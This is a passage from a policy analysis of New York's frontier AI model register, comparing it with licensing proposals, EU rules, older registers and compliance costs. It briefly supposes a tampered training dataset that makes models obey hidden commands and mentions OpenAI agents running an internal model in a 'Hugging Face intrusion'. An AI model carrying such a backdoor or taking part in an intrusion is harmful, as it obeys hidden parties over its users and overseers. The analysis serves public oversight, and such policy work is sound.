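| Significant owners | Not a separate item | Yes | None needed |
| Which models the company has | Yes | No | Transparency reports, for released models |
| Parameters, training compute and training data | Yes | No | No filing requires them |
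| Security measures | Yes | No | Safety framework |
| Test results | Yes | No | Summaries in transparency reports |
| Risks from in-house use | Not a separate item | No | Confidential summaries |

The statement tells an official who controls a developer and whom to call. Suppose researchers discover that someone has tampered with a popular training dataset so that models trained on it obey hidden commands. With the 2024 design, an official could look up which models used the data. In New York, the official would have to ask every developer. Section 1428, as the New York State Senate publishes it, makes the contact responsible for receiving inquiries but sets no deadline for answering them. With ten or fifteen companies on the list, the official might finish the calls in a morning, which is a reasonable argument for a short form.

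The lack of information about unreleased models is harder to defend. A developer could be halfway through its largest training run without having filed anything in New York that gives the model's size. The early proposals have a similar gap, because they require registration only before deployment. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that most of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were running on an internal research model that the company hadn't released. A register of deployed models would not have included that model. The EU's duty to notify before training is better timed, at least for models that a company intends to sell in Europe.

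DIGIT could narrow the gap by using its form to ask for each frontier model's name and training compute, though a developer might dispute its power to do so.

### Whether a register grows into a licence

Opponents of registers suspect that licensing will follow, and some supporters give them reason to. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" where policymakers want a licensing regime. Belfield outlines a sequence in which companies first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval both to train and to release. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list licensing among the things it could make possible.

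So far New York has moved in the opposite direction. The amendment that created its register also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The history of American drug law suggests that disasters do more than registers to bring in licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how a company in 1937 sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. A register of medicines wouldn't have saved the victims, because there was no toxicity test to record.

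The objection is much stronger against Hadfield's "off-switch", which would let officials suspend a model's registration if they found a serious enough risk. Every business using the model would then have to stop. McKernon and colleagues define licensing partly by the power to remove a product that fails to meet a licence's requirements. The off-switch would allow removal without published requirements, so a developer could be worse off than under a licence, with no standard to meet and nothing definite to appeal against. A legislature that wanted an off-switch would need to specify what counts as a serious enough risk, who decides, and how quickly a developer can get a hearing.

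*Certified Safe* proposes a licensing scheme modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. The proposal shows how much a full licence would add to registration.

| Stage | *Certified Safe* | New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Regulator authorises the run after reviewing the model's details, timetable, expected capabilities and security | Company has a disclosure statement on file |
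| During training | Regulator monitors the run and sets requirements for release; company plans a test for each | Company continues under its own safety framework |
| Before release | Company runs the tests; regulator verifies them and issues a deployment card if the model meets every requirement | Company publishes a transparency report |
| After release | Company follows the card's conditions | Company reports critical safety incidents |

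The company in the worked calendar was due to start pre-training on 1 March. In New York it can start once its paperwork is in order, but under the licensing scheme its chips would stand idle until the regulator agreed.

As evidence for this approach, *Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation, which it says has had two fatalities since 2010 with more than ten million flights a year. That figure predates the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, though air travel remains very safe. The comparison is also less persuasive because engineers know how much load a wing must bear and how to test it, whereas *Certified Safe* itself lists writing a complete set of requirements for AI models, and designing reliable tests for them, among the main obstacles to its scheme. It also identifies the risks that companies would use models in-house without approval, that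 a compute threshold would cover safe models, and that the process would slow American companies down.

The best argument for registering models before licensing them is that the tests are immature. But a register helps to improve the tests only if officials can see what companies tested and how, and New York's statement doesn't include that information.

### Trade secrets, small companies and open weights

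A register that followed the 2024 design would be a tempting target for spies because it would describe every leading model's architecture and how its developer protects the weights. McKernon and colleagues also warn that training techniques could help less careful developers build dangerous models, and that sharing data could intensify the race between companies. They recommend keeping the information confidential and requiring developers to submit only what the register needs.

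The register could reduce the risk further by recording security levels instead of descriptions. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND and reports that, in 2024, no AI company met level 3, the level likely to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. An entry giving only the level would reveal far less than a security manual, although it could still help a thief identify the company with the lowest level. New York's list creates little danger of this kind, because its most sensitive contents are probably the names of private investors.

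Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could burden companies with fewer resources, impede safety research and concentrate the market in a few well-resourced firms, and that many of these concerns also apply to registration. New York's $500 million threshold addresses most of this objection, and even the smaller customers of a large company don't have to file anything.

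Requiring customers to check registration would change that. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed this duty for individuals, companies and governments. By 2026 Hadfield had limited it to commercial buyers, who could face penalties for not checking, much as employers do if they don't check that a worker is legally allowed to work. A two-person business that paid for an AI bookkeeping service might then have to find out which model ran it. The service's provider could do the check more cheaply for all its customers.

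Registration is hardest to enforce for open-weight models. Hadfield suggests that software might need to verify a model's registration each time a customer calls it over the internet. A company that has downloaded the weights makes no such calls, and suspending the registration wouldn't delete its copy. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply to downloaded models. If it didn't, suspending a registration would shut off models that developers still control but do little about models whose weights they have released.

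### Companies that stay off the list

A developer with something to hide may not register. Hadfield and colleagues expect this and see a benefit in it, because registration would separate companies willing to follow a simple rule from those that deserve a closer look. That works only if officials can find the companies that don't register. New York's public list helps them do this for models already on sale, but not for a secret training run.

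Belfield proposes looking for the computers instead. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on how customers use the chips. They could also send coded challenges to chips at random, and a late reply would suggest a chip was busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. The method suits very large training runs, which need thousands of chips for months. It would be much less likely to find a small model trained to imitate a large one.

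### What existing registers show

Nobody appears to have measured whether registering foundation models prevents harm or helps officials respond faster. New York's registration duty hasn't taken effect yet. The available evidence comes from other kinds of AI disclosure and from older registers.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked up to 220 US federal agencies for the inventories of AI uses they had to publish. Nearly half had not published one, including agencies that were demonstrably using machine learning. The published entries were inconsistent. This record is discouraging because the agencies had no trade secrets to protect from competitors, although they also faced no daily penalty for failing to publish.

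A New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a covered tool. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. New York's DIGIT would have the same problem with a frontier developer that never publishes its training compute.

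Chemical regulation shows that a full register can still contain poor information. The European Chemicals Agency has repeatedly found that most of the registration files it selects for a detailed check lack some of the required safety data. The agency tends to select files that look incomplete, so the rate across all files is probably lower. Even so, an AI register that nobody audited would be unlikely to contain better information.

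Biosafety shows the limits of registration, even when it is combined with inspections. In 2015, American officials discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army laboratory that handled anthrax under the select agent rules, had been shipping live spores for about a decade in the belief that they were dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received them. The government knew Dugway handled anthrax, but a registration entry would not have revealed that its method for killing the spores didn't reliably work.

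None of these cases is close enough to New York's register to predict how it will perform. The register covers few companies, and they are rich and well known, so a much higher proportion should file than among employers or agencies. It would be more informative than the filing rate to measure how long developers take to answer an official's question, how often entries turn out to be wrong, and how many covered companies DIGIT discovers by other means. DIGIT could publish these figures in the annual reports it must produce from 2028.

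### What compliance costs

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that leans towards free markets, has estimated the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* describes how an analyst asked leading language models to read the act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or between half and one and a half full-time jobs. At $150 an hour, that would cost $160,500 to $421,500, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class.

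The estimate excludes the cost of registration, because the models read the 2025 version of the law, which had no register. It is also a prediction made without access to any company's timesheets. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable" and describes an earlier attempt, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok played compliance officers. The version of that work on the forum LessWrong concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials had, but the later AEI article says their figures were often similar to the official ones, with higher continuing costs. For comparison, the Commerce Department expected its abandoned quarterly survey to take each company about 330 hours a year.

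New York's fee could easily exceed the cost of preparing the disclosure statement alone. If lawyers spent 60 hours compiling the owners and contacts, at $500 an hour, the bill would be $30,000. The $600,000 share in the earlier example would be twenty times that.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in February that California and New York had aligned their rules closely enough to spare developers the large extra burden that supporters of federal pre-emption had predicted. Illinois has since added its own register and a yearly audit. The audit will probably cost far more than the registration, but no company has been audited yet, so no actual figure is available.

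Registration also burdens governments. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and audits, and warns that all four depend on expertise that agencies lack. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service. Almost any clerk can check New York's form, but a detailed register needs people who can tell whether a reported training run is plausible, so a more useful register is harder to staff. DIGIT can charge developers for its running costs, which should help it pay for experts, but it will compete with those developers to hire them. Of the people who worked on the *Trust but Verify* report by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

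### Whether one filing could serve several governments

New York can accept an equivalent federal incident rule, which is a limited form of mutual recognition. Under the New York State Legislature's text, DIGIT can designate guidance documents as well as laws and regulations, if they are meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It must withdraw the designation if the rule stops qualifying.

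Once DIGIT has designated a federal standard and a developer has chosen it, failing to meet that standard violates New York's Act. If the federal deadline were 24 hours, a developer that reported after 48 hours would violate the Act, even though the state's own deadline is 72 hours. A developer should therefore compare the two rules before declaring its choice.

The option also covers only incident reports, so a federal registration wouldn't replace the disclosure statement, the safety framework or the summaries of internal risk. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would be an obvious candidate for designation if Congress passed it, but the same bill would probably override New York's incident rule. A guidance document could come sooner because it needs no vote in Congress, but the White House has shown little interest in tougher rules. According to the Hoover Institution, the president withdrew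 a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order because he didn't want to hinder American leadership in AI.

A single registration form for New York and Illinois would be easy to design. But neither law requires its agency to accept the other state's filing, and each state would still want its own fee and an up-to-date contact. A common incident form, which California could also use, would be more valuable because staff have to complete it under pressure. They would have to file it within 72 hours to meet New York's deadline, which would also satisfy California's 15-day deadline.

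States could share what they receive even if developers kept filing separately with each state. Narayan suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential safety reports between states. New York's exemption from public-records requests wouldn't cover a copy held in another state, so DIGIT would need to check the other state's rules before sending anything sensitive.

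The filings required in different jurisdictions have too little in common for one to replace another. New York's statement contains no compute figure, which is the main thing the European Commission asks for, and neither filing contains the content tests China requires. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise each other's registrations and eventually share one international register. Belfield goes further, proposing an international agency to certify national rules and a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without certification.

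A common core record is more realistic. It could hold the developer's identity and contact details, the model's name, and its training compute and how that was calculated. Each government could then add its own questions. The states and the EU would first have to agree on what counts as training compute, since their current rules can give different totals for the same model. They would also have to agree on confidentiality, because a developer might be willing to tell the Commission the size of its next model but unwilling to tell every government that joined the scheme.
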